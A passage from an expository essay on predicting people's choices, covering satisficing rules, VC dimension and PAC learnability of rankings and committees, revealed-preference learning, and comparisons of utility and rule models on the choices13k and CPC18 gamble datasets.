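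One group of 60 people had to keep track of everything themselves. The screen changed the keys and the layout every round, so they couldn't just rest a finger on the right key. For another group of 60, the screen showed what each option paid once they had tried it. Banovetz and Oprea classified people by their choices in the second half of the tasks:

| Behaviour | Kept track themselves | Computer kept track |
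|---|---|---|
| Followed the best rule | 35% | 72% |
| Chose with little regard to past payoffs | 42% | 3% |

Confusion about the instructions explains only part of the gap. Among people who made at most one mistake in a quiz about the instructions, 50% of the first group followed the best rule, compared with 85% of the second. Banovetz and Oprea also ran a version in which people had to keep track themselves while doing a second task. These people took twice as long to decide, but their rules were no simpler overall, so general difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap.

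Both groups faced the same payoffs and probabilities, so a utility function over money gives the same prediction for both, whatever attitude to risk it represents. It therefore can't account for the difference between them.

However, besides saving people the trouble of remembering, the screen may have prompted them to try new options, because it showed a question mark under any option they hadn't tried. That wouldn't easily explain another finding. Among the people who did well in the quiz and followed the best rule, 75% of those who kept track themselves used the three-state version and always started with the same option. When the computer kept track, 79% used the four-state version. The hypothesis that people avoid extra states can predict the habit of always starting with the same option, but a utility function over money can't, since the two options are tied at the start.

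The participants weren't choosing from lists, so the experiment tested Salant's premise but not his theorems. It also doesn't show how much of the burden comes from memory. In an earlier experiment by Oprea, people would pay to avoid rules with more states even when they could see the full history of events, which suggests that they dislike processing the information more than remembering it.

### Adding the cost of thinking

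A defender of utility functions can reply that these agents do maximise, once we count the effort of choosing. In the example with 100 flights, maximising takes 98 more states than satisficing and raises the average rating by 5.6 points. If we subtract a tenth of a point for each state, the extra states take away 9.8 points, more than the traveller gains, so she is better off satisficing. Salant's second theorem supports this reply, since it derives satisficing from maximising expected utility with a limited number of states.

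Counting the effort of searching can also produce new predictions. Suppose the fares on a long list are equally likely to be £100, £140, £180 or £220, and reading about one more flight takes the traveller a fixed amount of effort. If the best fare so far is £140, another look saves her £40 a quarter of the time, or £10 on average. If the best is £180, it saves her £30 on average. An observer who sees her accept £140 and refuse £180 can infer that she values the effort of a look at between £10 and £30.

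Now suppose all the fares double, and she knows it. If the observer knows only that she used to accept anything up to £150, he will predict that she reads the whole list without finding a satisfactory fare. If he uses the cost of each look, he will predict that she stops earlier. When the best fare she has seen is £280, another look would save her £20 on average, so she will accept £280 if a look costs her more than that and hold out for £200 if it costs less. He can also predict that she will become less choosy if the website slows down.

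Simon had considered this reply in 1955. He accepted that if we could measure both the payoffs and the cost of finding alternatives, we could work out how long an agent should keep searching. But he argued that people generally don't know these costs. The person selling her house has a similar problem. Her best policy is to refuse any offer below the average price she would get by waiting, but to calculate that average she needs to know the probabilities of all future offers. Simon thought she would instead start with a high price, see what people offered, and adjust her price.

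The two accounts predict different behaviour just after the fares double. If the traveller works out her best standard from the new fares, she should change it before her next purchase. If she adjusts as Simon suggested, she should turn down several flights she would later accept, and relax her standard only as she keeps failing to find one cheap enough. After enough purchases, both accounts may predict the same standard.

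The cost also makes the observer's work harder, because he has to estimate it, find out what fares the traveller expects, and calculate the standard that follows from them. Rubinstein doubts that we have to explain a standard this way. He suggests treating it as a fact about the agent, like the fixed share of income that his consumer spends on one good. The observer then needs only the standard and the order of the list, as long as fares stay the same.

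By itself, the original utility function, which ranked the flights by price, wrongly predicted the £95 flight in both orders. Combined with a cost, it helps the observer work out which fares will satisfy her and how her standard will change. But he has to estimate the cost from some choices and then test it on others, as with the concern for other people's earnings in the ultimatum game.

Banovetz and Oprea tested whether people choose simpler rules to avoid the effort of keeping track of states. In a further version of their experiment, the computer kept track for the first ten tasks and then stopped. If that effort matters, some people should have switched to simpler rules at that point. People who lost the computer's help were five times as likely to switch as people who had it throughout.

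## How many observed choices are needed to predict the next one?

An observer who doesn't know an agent's rule or aims may still have a record of its choices. To predict the next choice from that record, the observer has to assume some connection between choices. One such assumption is that the choices fit a ranking of the options, and we can count how many patterns of choice this rules out.

Suppose a tenant chooses between four flats, A to D. An offer could be any of six pairs, four sets of three, or the full set. She can pick either flat from a pair, any of three from a set of three, and any of four from the full set, so the number of choice functions is

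2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 64 × 81 × 4 = 20,736

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict rankings of the four flats, so only one choice function in 864 fits a ranking.

If the observer allows all 20,736 possible patterns of choice, he can't use her past choices to predict what she will pick from a set he hasn't seen her choose from. Even after he has watched her choose from ten of the 11 sets, any pick from the last one is consistent with those choices. If he assumes her choices fit a ranking, three can be enough. Suppose she takes D from all four flats, C from A, B and C, and B from A and B. Her ranking must be D, C, B, A, and he can predict her choices from the other eight sets.

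The gap widens quickly. Ten flats have 3,628,800 rankings, while the number of choice functions has 690 digits.

### Probably approximately correct

Those three choices were the ones the observer needed, but he usually can't pick which choices he sees. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for learning in this situation. Suppose a source such as a letting agency produces offers at random, each independent of the others. The observer watches the tenant choose from some of them, picks any ranking that fits those choices, and uses it to predict her choices from later offers.

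He asks for a probability of at least 1 − δ that his ranking will mispredict no more than a share ε of her later choices. He allows for some errors, ε, because a small sample may miss offers that rarely come up. He allows a chance δ of more errors than that because the agency may, by bad luck, keep repeating the same offer. This is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

With ten flats, 172 observations are enough to be 95% confident of predicting at least 90% of her choices. Any ranking that would mispredict more than 10% of them has at most a 0.9 chance of fitting one random observation, and at most a 0.9¹⁷² chance, or about one in 74 million, of fitting all 172. Since there are about 3.6 million rankings, the chance that any such ranking fits the whole record is below 5%.

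An observer who assumes nothing about how she chooses can predict her choice from a set only if he has already seen her choose from it. There are 1,013 sets of two or more flats. If they are all equally likely, he needs about 2,300 observations to see nine tenths of them, and he can only guess what she would take from the rest.

### VC dimension

Counting rankings gives a rough answer, and it fails for classes with infinitely many members, such as all the ways to put weights on a car's features. A better measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which every combination of answers fits some member of the class. The answers to some of these questions can't help an observer predict the answers to the rest.

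Suppose the tenant has eight flats, A to H, and the observer asks her to compare H with each of the other seven. Whatever she answers, a ranking fits if it puts H below the flats she prefers to it and above the rest. With any eight comparisons, however, some combination of answers fits no ranking. If we draw the flats as dots and the comparisons as lines between them, eight lines between eight dots must include a loop, and the tenant could answer in a circle around it, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The VC dimension of rankings of eight flats is therefore 7, and by the same argument it is N − 1 for N alternatives. If the observer doesn't assume a ranking, the tenant could answer all 28 possible comparisons in any combination, so the VC dimension is 28.

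For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of observations an observer needs is roughly proportional to the VC dimension. More exactly, it is of the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε

so halving the share of errors he will accept doubles the number of observations.

Kalai (2003) proved the central result about rankings in *Learnability and rationality of choice*: choices governed by a ranking of N alternatives can be learned from a number of examples proportional to N, even when the agent chooses from sets of any size. He also proved that rankings are optimal in this respect among classes that treat all alternatives alike, meaning that renaming the alternatives in any member of the class gives another member. Rankings form such a class, because swapping the names of two flats in a ranking gives another ranking.

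An observer who knows how the alternatives differ may need far fewer choices. If he knows that the tenant uses a checklist of location, balcony and bath, but not their order or whether she likes or dislikes each one, only 3! × 2³ = 48 of the 40,320 rankings remain. If he knows that a car buyer adds up weights for 20 features, the VC dimension is 20, compared with 1,048,575 for arbitrary rankings of the same million or so cars.

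Knowing the features matters most when options seldom repeat. If the tenant never sees the same flat twice, then whichever of the next two flats she picks, some ranking fits that choice and all her past ones. The observer can then predict her choice only if he assumes something about why she ranks flats as she does.

### Committees that choose in circles

Suppose three flatmates choose between flats by majority vote. Each has a ranking of the flats, but as a group they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking fits these choices, so we might expect them to be much harder to learn.

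The number of observed choices needed to predict the next one grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the set of possible choice rules. For three-member committees choosing between pairs from N alternatives by majority rule, Salant (2007) proved in *On the learnability of majority rule* that this dimension is at least 3(N − 2) and less than 99N. It is also less than 3N log₂ N, which is the tighter limit for any realistic number of alternatives.

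| VC dimension | 100 alternatives | 1,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 99 | 999 |
| Three-member committee | 294 to 1,993 | 2,994 to 29,897 |
| No assumption | 4,950 | 499,500 |

Predicting a committee's choices takes more observations than predicting those of one person with a ranking, but the number needed still grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. With no assumption about how the choices are made, it grows with the square of the number of alternatives. A ranking is therefore sufficient but not necessary for predicting choices from relatively few observations. The result also applies to a single person who compares options on three criteria and picks the one that wins on at least two.

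Rankings still have an advantage if the observer wants certainty, because they can be taught with fewer choices. Someone who knows a ranking of five alternatives can teach it to him with four comparisons, each between neighbours in the ranking. To learn how a committee chooses, he may need all ten. In Salant's example, the observer has seen a committee make every choice except the one between 1 and 5, and all nine fit the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. He still can't be certain that it will choose 1 over 5. If one member has that ranking, another has it with 5 moved to the top, and the third has it with 1 moved to the bottom, the committee makes those nine choices but chooses 5 over 1.

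The observer can need fewer observations if he sees the committee members' individual comparisons. With 100 alternatives, the members could teach him their three rankings with 297 comparisons. If he saw only the committee's decisions, he would in the worst case need all 4,950 to learn its choices exactly.

Predicting a committee may also take more computation than predicting an agent with a single ranking. To find a ranking that fits a record of pairwise choices, the observer can repeatedly pick an alternative that hasn't lost to any of the others remaining and rank it next. Salant gives no comparably quick method for finding three rankings whose majority fits the record. The guarantee covers only how many choices the observer must see, so he may still struggle to compute a prediction from them.

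The number of observations needed grows with the number of committee members, and a large enough committee can produce any pattern of pairwise choices. Close votes cause this difficulty. If at least two thirds of the members support every decision, the limit of 99N holds for a committee of any size.

Kalai (2001), an earlier version of *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, asked how far learnability could replace rationality as an assumption in economics. Salant's committees are a good reason to take this idea seriously for prediction. But assuming that an agent is learnable isn't enough, because the observer also has to pick a class of choice functions. An observer who assumes that a committee chooses by a ranking will keep getting its circular choices wrong.

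### Learning from purchases

A shopper can choose between baskets with any quantities of bread, cheese and other goods, so the number of alternatives is unlimited. Economists have usually asked whether some utility function fits her past purchases. Predicting her next purchase is harder, because many functions may fit the past ones.

Beigman and Vohra (2006), in *Learning from revealed preference*, proved that without further assumptions, no finite number of observed purchases guarantees good predictions for every consumer who maximises a utility function and every source of prices. This means that the class of all demand functions, which specify what such a consumer buys at each set of prices, is not learnable.

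They also found that some classes are learnable, including consumers whose purchases change only gradually with income (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2024, *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*). Suppose an extra £1 of income never changes a shopper's purchases of bread by more than 0.1 loaves. If she buys six loaves when her income is £100, she must buy between 5.5 and 6.5 at the same prices when it is £105. With a known limit like this, the observer can make the average squared error in his predicted baskets as small as he likes by observing enough purchases, and the number he needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the accuracy he wants.

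Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, looked for classes of utility functions for which the observer can also compute his predictions quickly. In the simplest class, utility is linear, so each kilo of a food is worth a fixed amount to the shopper. Suppose a stall has one kilo of each food and will sell any fraction of it. The shopper buys the food that gives her the most value per pound spent until it runs out, then moves on to the next best, and continues until she has spent her budget.

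The observer can predict her purchases without finding her utilities. Suppose coffee costs £6 a kilo and tea £4, and she buys more coffee than tea. Coffee must be worth at least 6/4 = 1.5 times as much to her as tea. The next day coffee costs £10 and tea still costs £4, and she buys more tea, so coffee is worth at most 2.5 times as much. If coffee then falls to £5, it costs 1.25 times as much as tea, and he can predict that she will buy more coffee than tea. If coffee costs £8, twice as much as tea, he can't predict which she will buy more of, because coffee could be worth more or less than twice as much to her as tea.

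Zadimoghaddam and Roth's method keeps an upper and a lower limit like these for every pair of goods. With n goods, it needs roughly n²/ε purchases. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014), Balcan, Daniely and colleagues reduced this to roughly n/ε and proved that no method can do substantially better. For 100 goods, that is about a hundredth as many purchases.

Linear utility is a crude assumption, since a second kilo of coffee is usually worth less than the first. Zadimoghaddam and Roth also allow the value of each good to fall as the shopper buys more of it, as long as that value doesn't depend on the other goods. The observer divides each good's quantity into small steps and compares the values of extra amounts at each step, so he has to track far more ratios. With 20 steps per good, the method's guarantee requires nearly 500 times as many observed purchases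 as it does for linear utility, and the basket he predicts is only approximately right.

Some classes of utility function can be learned from very little data. Balcan and colleagues show that if a shopper wants bread and cheese only in a fixed ratio, one purchase reveals that ratio. One purchase is also enough if she spends a fixed share of her income on bread. But a single basket can fit both classes, as the six loaves and 14 pieces of cheese did. One purchase is therefore enough only if the observer assumes the right class, and he needs further purchases at other prices to check that assumption.

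This also limits how useful an observer will find the theorem that any consistent purchases fit a utility function that is easy to maximise. Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that functions built to fit a record typically take as many bits to write down as the record, so they tend to fit the past closely and predict poorly. They add that an easy function can't reliably predict an agent that maximises a hard one, because anyone could then use the easy function to solve the agent's hard problem quickly.

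### Uncertainty and overfitting

Economists sometimes make a theory more flexible after it fails, and VC dimension shows how much extra data the flexibility may require. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, calculated the VC dimension of three theories of choice under uncertainty.

The usual example of failure comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and one ball is drawn. For the same prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

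Max–min expected utility fits these choices. In this theory, the agent considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case. If the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, the worst-case chance of winning is 0 for a bet on black and 1/3 for a bet on red. A bet on black or yellow always has a 2/3 chance of winning, while the chance for a bet on red or yellow could be as low as 1/3. Choquet expected utility also fits these choices. It gives each event its own weight, and the weights for black and yellow don't have to add up to the weight for "black or yellow".

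Basu and Echenique studied choices between two bets whose payoffs depend on which of several states occurs, such as which colour of ball is drawn. They assumed that the agent is risk-neutral and cares only about the amounts and the uncertainty.

| Theory | VC dimension with 10 states | VC dimension with 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | At least 252 | At least 184,756 |
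| Max–min expected utility | Infinite | Infinite |

An observer can learn to predict an expected-utility maximiser's choices from a modest number of observations. For Choquet expected utility, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of states. For max–min expected utility with three or more states, no number of observations is enough to guarantee good predictions.

A picture with three states helps explain the infinite result. Each possible assignment of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the agent's set of these points is a region with no dents. A disc in the triangle can have any number of small, separate slices marked around its edge. For each slice, the observer can offer a choice between a bet and a sure amount, designed so that the agent takes the bet only if its region avoids that slice. Cutting any selection of slices off the disc leaves a region with no dents,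 so every combination of answers fits some possible region, however many slices there are.

A theory this flexible is prone to overfitting, or matching the observed choices so closely that it predicts new ones badly. The observer can reduce this risk by restricting the theory. For example, assuming that the agent considers only the probabilities in a shape with at most five corners makes the VC dimension finite. The number of adjustable numbers in a theory isn't a reliable measure of the risk, since some theories with only one have infinite VC dimension, as Basu and Echenique note.

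The same figures show how easily an experiment can make a theory look better than it is. With ten states, an experimenter can design a set of at most ten choices that expected utility will fit whatever the participants do. For max–min, such a set can contain a thousand choices.

Assuming a particular theory of how an agent discounts the future can reduce the number of observed choices needed to predict the next one. Suppose an agent compares plans that pay different amounts in each of T years. If the observer allows any declining weights for later years, the VC dimension is close to T. In *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, Chase and Prasad (2019) proved that it grows only with the logarithm of T for the three most common theories of how people discount the future. In one of these, each year of delay multiplies a payoff's value by the same number.

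They acknowledge that people probably don't do such calculations before choosing, but report that experiments have often found the theories accurate. They also show that an observer who can pick his own questions needs far fewer answers. For example, he can ask whether someone would rather have £50 now or £100 in a year. If she would wait, he raises the first amount to £75, and if not, he lowers it to £25. Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions he knows to within 10p how much she values £100 in a year.

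### When the source changes

All the PAC guarantees assume that future choices come from the same source as past ones. The commuter's observer had made 200 correct predictions before the bridge closed, but none of the situations he had sampled included a closed bridge.

A ranking doesn't remove this problem. Suppose every offer the tenant has received included H, her favourite, and she took it each time. The observer knows that H is at the top, so he will predict perfectly while H is available. Once someone else rents it, he has no basis for predicting her next choice, because all 5,040 rankings of the other seven flats fit her record equally well.

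The assumption of independent draws can also fail. Salant gives the example of a legislature, which often votes on whether to replace the current law with a new proposal. The winner of one vote becomes an option in the next, so the pairs aren't independent. He left open how many decisions an observer would need to see in that case.

### When the agent only roughly fits

The guarantees so far also assume that some function in the class fits the agent's choices exactly. Balcan and colleagues point out that a shopper may sometimes depart from her preferences. If the best linear utility function mispredicts a share η of her purchases, an observer with enough data can find one that mispredicts at most η + ε. So if the best function is wrong 10% of the time, the observer can get close to a 10% error rate, but can't get below it with more data of the same kind unless he changes the class.

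He will usually need more observations than before. In the standard guarantees, the number now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The computation can also be harder. When no ranking fits all the pairwise choices in the record, he has to look for the ranking with the fewest errors, and no known method always finds it quickly.

The error from a rough fit depends on how often the exceptions come up. Suppose an agent follows a ranking of 100 alternatives except on ten pairs. An observer who knows the ranking and ignores the exceptions mispredicts 0.2% of choices if all 4,950 pairs are equally likely. If half of the agent's choices involve those ten pairs, the observer is wrong half the time and should learn them separately. Learning them takes little data, because Salant shows that the class of choice functions with at most K departures from a known ranking has a VC dimension of K.

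Errors caused by the order of the options are harder to correct. For the traveller who is satisfied with any flight for £150 or less, the order in which two flights appear decides her choice in four of the ten possible pairs. If a website shows her two flights at a time, with every pair and both orders equally likely, any ranking of the flights is wrong half the time on those four pairs. Even the best ranking therefore mispredicts 20% of her choices, however many the observer has seen.

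If he instead assumes that she takes the first flight within some price limit, two observed choices can be enough to predict the rest. With two flights on the list, she takes the first if it is within her limit and the second if it isn't. Once he has seen her take the £140 flight and pass over the £180 flight when each was listed first, he can predict every choice she makes from these pairs, because none of the five fares lies between £140 and £180.

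## Do utility models or rule models predict people's choices better?

The traveller was invented to follow a price limit, so that rule predicted her choices better than any ranking of the flights. With real people, researchers have to fit utility models and rule models to some choices and test them on others. Which kind predicts better depends on what an observer wants to predict, such as one person's next choice, the share of a group that picks each option, or how a market responds to a change in prices.

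### Scoring predictions of unseen choices

Suppose researchers give people 1,000 problems, each a choice between two gambles, and record the share of people who take the left gamble in each. They adjust a model's parameters to fit the shares in 900 of the problems, then use it to predict the shares in the other 100. A model that only reproduces the shares it was fitted to will predict the other 100 badly.

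Researchers usually score a model by its mean squared error. They square the difference between the predicted and actual share for each unseen problem, then average the squares. If the model predicts 60% and the actual share is 70%, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. A miss of 20 percentage points counts four times as much as a miss of 10.

Even a perfect model would have some error. If 25 people each independently have a 50% chance of taking the left gamble, the share who take it will typically be about 10 percentage points from 50%, so the model's expected squared error on that problem would be 0.01.

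### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Participants chose between two gambles with various payoffs and probabilities, and were paid based on one of their choices, picked at random. The main analysis of the data, known as choices13k, covers 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset.

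The expected-utility model in this study turns the expected utilities of the two gambles into a predicted share, using the same kind of formula that gave the mouse an 80% chance of going to the cheese. Peterson and colleagues used a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that can approximate almost any function, to find the shape of the utility function. If the model predicts badly, a poor choice of curve is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

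They then relaxed the model's assumptions one at a time. Prospect theory adds a second curve, which allows for people treating a 10% chance as if it were, say, 15%. A "value-based" model can give a gamble any score, but it scores each gamble separately. A "context-dependent" model takes both gambles into account together and can predict any split of choices between them.

The last step removes the strong assumption that each gamble has its own score, regardless of the alternative. Suppose 60% of people choose gamble A over B, and 60% choose B over C. Under that assumption the odds multiply, so the odds of choosing A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A context-dependent model could predict 55% or 90% instead.

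The expected-utility model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose in 81.4% of unseen problems, compared with 82.3% for prospect theory and 84.8% for the context-dependent network. A single utility function therefore predicts the more popular option nearly as well as the other models do. The models differ more in how well they predict the share of people who choose each option.

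Peterson and colleagues found that some of the largest differences between the simpler theories and the network came from problems in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. For example, one gamble might pay £20 or £21 and the other £18 or £19. The two differ in value by about £2, as do £48 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If utility is roughly proportional to money, the expected-utility model predicts a similar split in people's choices in both problems. But almost anyone can see that £20 or £21 is better than £18 or £19, while people may well be divided between the certain £48 and the even chance of £100.

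To handle such cases, they built a "mixture of theories". It has two utility functions and two curves for weighting probabilities, and how much it uses each one depends on both gambles. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model predicts that a fixed share of choices will go to it, regardless of utilities. The model predicted the majority's choice in 84.2% of problems, nearly as many as the unrestricted network, and needed less data.

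### Twelve rules and a set of weights

In the preprint *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) tried to predict the same data with twelve fixed rules and no utility function for money. Four rules each compare the gambles on a single feature: the lowest payoff, the highest payoff, the midpoint between those two, or the most likely payoff. Two pick the gamble favoured by the most striking or second most striking difference between the payoffs. Two are designed to avoid regret, and two to avoid disappointment. The last two represent inattention, one by always picking the left gamble and the other by always picking the right.

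Suppose the left gamble pays £30 for certain, and the right one pays £100 with a 40% chance and otherwise nothing. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only six of the rules have any weight.

| Rule | Picks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Higher lowest payoff | Left | 10% |
| Higher highest payoff | Right | 10% |
| Higher midpoint | Right | 5% |
| Higher most likely payoff | Left | 15% |
| Always left | Left | 30% |
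| Always right | Right | 30% |

The model predicts that 10 + 15 + 30 = 55% of people take the left gamble. If a rule doesn't favor either gamble, the model drops it and scales up the other weights.

The rules themselves have no adjustable numbers, but the weights do. For each problem, the model calculates twelve features, such as the difference between the gambles' expected payoffs. Each rule then gets a score

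s = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₂z₁₂

where the z's are the features, and a and the b's are fitted numbers. A rule's weight is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all twelve rules. Since only the differences between scores matter, one rule's numbers can all be set to zero, which leaves 11 × 13 = 143 numbers to fit.

Seror also refitted the models of Peterson and colleagues. These are the average errors over 50 random splits of the problems, with 90% for fitting and 10% for testing:

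| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.0222 |
| Prospect theory | 0.0206 |
| Value-based network | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent network | 0.0134 |
| Random Rule Model | 0.0117 |
| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 |

The expected-utility model is typically off by about 15 percentage points and the rule model by about 11. The rule model closes 97% of the gap between expected utility and the mixture of theories. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because each recorded share comes from a limited number of people.

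The mixture of theories, which narrowly beats the rules, is built from utility functions. The three best models in the table all process both gambles together. Another model in Seror's paper did better than any of them, with an error of 0.0096. It uses boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and it contains neither a utility function nor a list of recognisable rules. For predicting group shares, the evidence is strongly against a single utility function for everyone, but it doesn't show that rules beat a flexible combination of utility functions.

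The rules predict better than the mixture of theories when researchers use less than about 70% of the problems for fitting. They are also less prone to fitting noise. When Seror shuffled the shares among the problems, leaving nothing to learn, the rule model could fit them no better than a constant guess, while the mixture of theories cut the error of a constant guess by about 80%.

### What do the inattention rules do?

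The two inattention rules have about 54% of the weight, which Seror attributes partly to careless answers from online participants. But their weights change from problem to problem, so they can capture more than carelessness.

If the model had only these two rules, the predicted share for the left gamble would depend on the difference between the rules' scores, which is a weighted sum of the features. If that difference were 0.1 for each pound by which the left gamble's expected payoff exceeds the right's, a £10 advantage would give the left gamble a predicted share of e / (e + 1) = 73%. This is the prediction of a model in which people compare expected payoffs and sometimes make mistakes. The "inattention" rules can therefore reintroduce the kind of calculation that the other rules were meant to replace.

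Seror acknowledges that the two rules may get some of their weight from fitting errors that the other rules leave. Without these two, the model's error rises to 0.0201, so it closes only about 19% of the gap instead of 97%. It still beats expected utility and prospect theory, but not the value-based network.

That comparison puts the rule model at a disadvantage, though. When all the remaining rules pick the same gamble, the rule model predicts that everyone takes it, whereas the expected-utility model allows for mistakes. A fairer test would keep the two inattention rules but give them equal weight on every problem. They could then add random mistakes without helping to identify the better gamble.

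The weights also may not describe how people decide. Seror estimated them by a second method, which gave the inattention rules only 23% of the weight. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that most of the rules' scores are simple weighted sums of the features. The model can still predict well, just as a utility function can predict someone who doesn't use it, but the weights don't establish that people spend half their time not paying attention.

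### New people and new problems

A model may predict unseen problems well because they come from the same experiment as the problems it was fitted to. Seror therefore applied the models fitted to choices13k, without adjusting them, to CPC18, a separate dataset of 354,400 choices by 686 people in 180 problems.

He scored the models on both the shares and each individual choice. For an individual choice, the score is the squared difference between the predicted probability that the person would take the left gamble and the outcome, which is 1 if they took it and 0 if not. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

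| Model | Error for group shares | Error for individual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random Rule Model | 0.0148 | 0.195 |
| Context-dependent network | 0.0173 | 0.198 |
| Expected utility | 0.0318 | 0.211 |
| Value-based network | 0.0323 | 0.212 |
| Prospect theory | 0.0325 | 0.212 |
| Mixture of theories | 0.0943 | 0.271 |

The rules transferred best to the new data, and their error in predicting group shares was less than half that of expected utility. The mixture of theories did worse than always predicting 50%. Seror suggests that much of the mixture's earlier success was specific to the first dataset. Flexibility alone can't explain the failure, because the context-dependent network has even fewer restrictions and transferred nearly as well as the rules. Someone else should repeat the transfer before anyone relies on this result, to check that the failure doesn't come from how the model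 was moved to the new data.

The test also covers only one kind of choice. The people and problems were new, but everyone still chose between two gambles with money at stake, so the test doesn't show that weights learned from gambles would help predict who buys insurance.

The gap between the models is smaller for individual choices. Compared with always predicting 50%, expected utility reduces the error by 0.039 and the rules reduce it by 0.055. Even knowing exactly what share of a group picks each gamble helps little in predicting one member's choice. If 60% of people take the left gamble, an observer who knows only that can't expect an error below 0.24 for any one person.

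### Could each person still have a utility function?

The expected-utility model in these comparisons uses one utility function for everyone. If people have different utility functions, the model can mispredict their choices even when every person maximises expected utility.

Suppose a group of people choose between £50 for certain and a coin toss that pays either a prize or nothing. Forty per cent maximise their average winnings, so they take the toss if the prize is more than £100. The others maximise the average square root of their winnings, so they take it only if the prize is more than £200. So 40% take the toss whether the prize is £110 or £190. To predict both shares, a single utility function would have to give £110 and £190 the same utility. But then it would predict that half the group would choose £110 over £190.

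A mixture of rules could fit this group well even though nobody in it follows the rules. Seror similarly notes that his own results can't distinguish one person switching between rules from different people using different rules. Researchers need many choices from each person to find out whether a utility function describes that person.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, collected 50 decisions from each of about 170 students. In each decision, a student divided a budget among three securities, whose prices varied between decisions. The computer would pick one of the three with equal probability, and the student would receive one token for each unit of it she had bought.

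Dembo and colleagues scored each student by how much her budgets would have to shrink before her choices fitted a utility function. Suppose the first security costs 1 and the second costs 2, and she buys one unit of the first and two of the second, for a total of 5. She could have had the same chances of the same payoffs for 4 by buying two units of the first and one of the second. Her choice wastes a fifth of her budget, so her score is 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

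They calculated the score for three kinds of utility function. The first could be any function that increases with the amount of each security. The second must also give a higher value to a plainly better set of chances, which rules out the wasteful purchase above. The third must have the expected-utility form.

| Kind of utility function | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Any that prefers more to less | 63.1% |
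| Also respects plainly better chances | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 16.1% |

Most students' choices therefore come close to fitting some utility function over bundles of securities, but few come close to fitting expected utility. Violations of the independence axiom, as in Allais's example, are only a small part of the reason. At the 0.95 standard, 72% of students fail the second test, and only 12% pass it but fail the third. For 85% of students, the departure from the second kind of function is larger than the further departure from expected utility.

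To improve his predictions, an observer might try one of the many alternatives to expected utility that drop independence but keep a consistent ranking that favors better chances. These could account for the 12%, but not the 72%. Similarly, in choices13k, assuming that people distort probabilities reduced the error by only 7%.

Theories that allow people's preferences to go in circles can't explain these choices either, because every student whose choices failed to fit a utility function had broken the weak axiom by contradicting herself between just two decisions.

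These scores measure how well the best possible utility function fits choices the students have already made, not how well it predicts new ones. Students who were careless with the mouse on a three-dimensional graph would also score lower, even if they knew exactly what they wanted. The findings are a reason to expect errors from any utility function, but they don't show whether a rule would make fewer.

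### Predicting one person

Friedman and Sunder (2011), in *Risky Curves*, reviewed 60 years of attempts to measure people's utility functions for money. They concluded that nobody had found any that helped predict choices outside the data used to fit them. They also found no practical use of such functions in finance, insurance or gambling, industries that make their money from risk.

Much of the review is about whether an observer could guess someone's utility function from her age, sex or wealth. Hans Binswanger offered more than 100 farmers in India a choice of eight bets, ranging from a safe payment to a risky bet with a higher average payoff. Only luck in the earlier bets significantly affected how much risk they took; wealth, schooling, age and caste did not. In a survey of 24 findings, only half supported the common view that women avoid risk more than men.

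Even if utility functions have nothing to do with such characteristics, measuring each person's utility function might still help predict her choices. Friedman and Sunder compare this possibility to blood types, which an observer can't guess from someone's age but can use to predict how she will react to a transfusion. They argue that utility functions haven't been useful in this way so far. Binswanger, and a researcher who ran a similar study in the Philippines, tried and failed to use farmers' choices between bets to predict whether they would adopt new farming methods.

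One early study did better. In 1955, the psychologist Ward Edwards estimated utility functions for five students and used them to predict their later choices between bets far more accurately than guessing would. But the utility functions were nearly straight lines, so they predicted little better than the amounts of money themselves. The accuracy came mainly from separate curves for how each student treated probabilities.

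In *The Brain is not “as-if”*, Volz and Gigerenzer endorse Friedman and Sunder's conclusion and say that people, including experts, rely on simple rules instead. They cite a 1989 review of 45 studies that followed how people gathered information before choosing, for example by tracking their eye movements. Most people used strategies that didn't trade one feature against another. People made such trade-offs mainly when there were few options and features, or after they had eliminated most of the options.

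Experiments with two gambles are therefore a favourable setting for utility functions, because there is little to compare. Someone choosing between 40 flats may behave more like the tenant with her checklist. People often use simple rules, but to predict a particular person, the observer has to find out which rule she uses and whether she keeps to it.

The work of Peterson and colleagues is the best reply to at least the broadest form of Friedman and Sunder's claim. Their expected-utility model predicted most majority choices in problems that weren't used to fit it. They also adjusted two models to individual participants and tested them on those participants' choices in other problems. The mixture of theories had a mean squared error of 0.058, and the best standard version of prospect theory had 0.063. These errors are much larger than those for groups, partly because one person's choices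 are less regular than the average of many people's choices.

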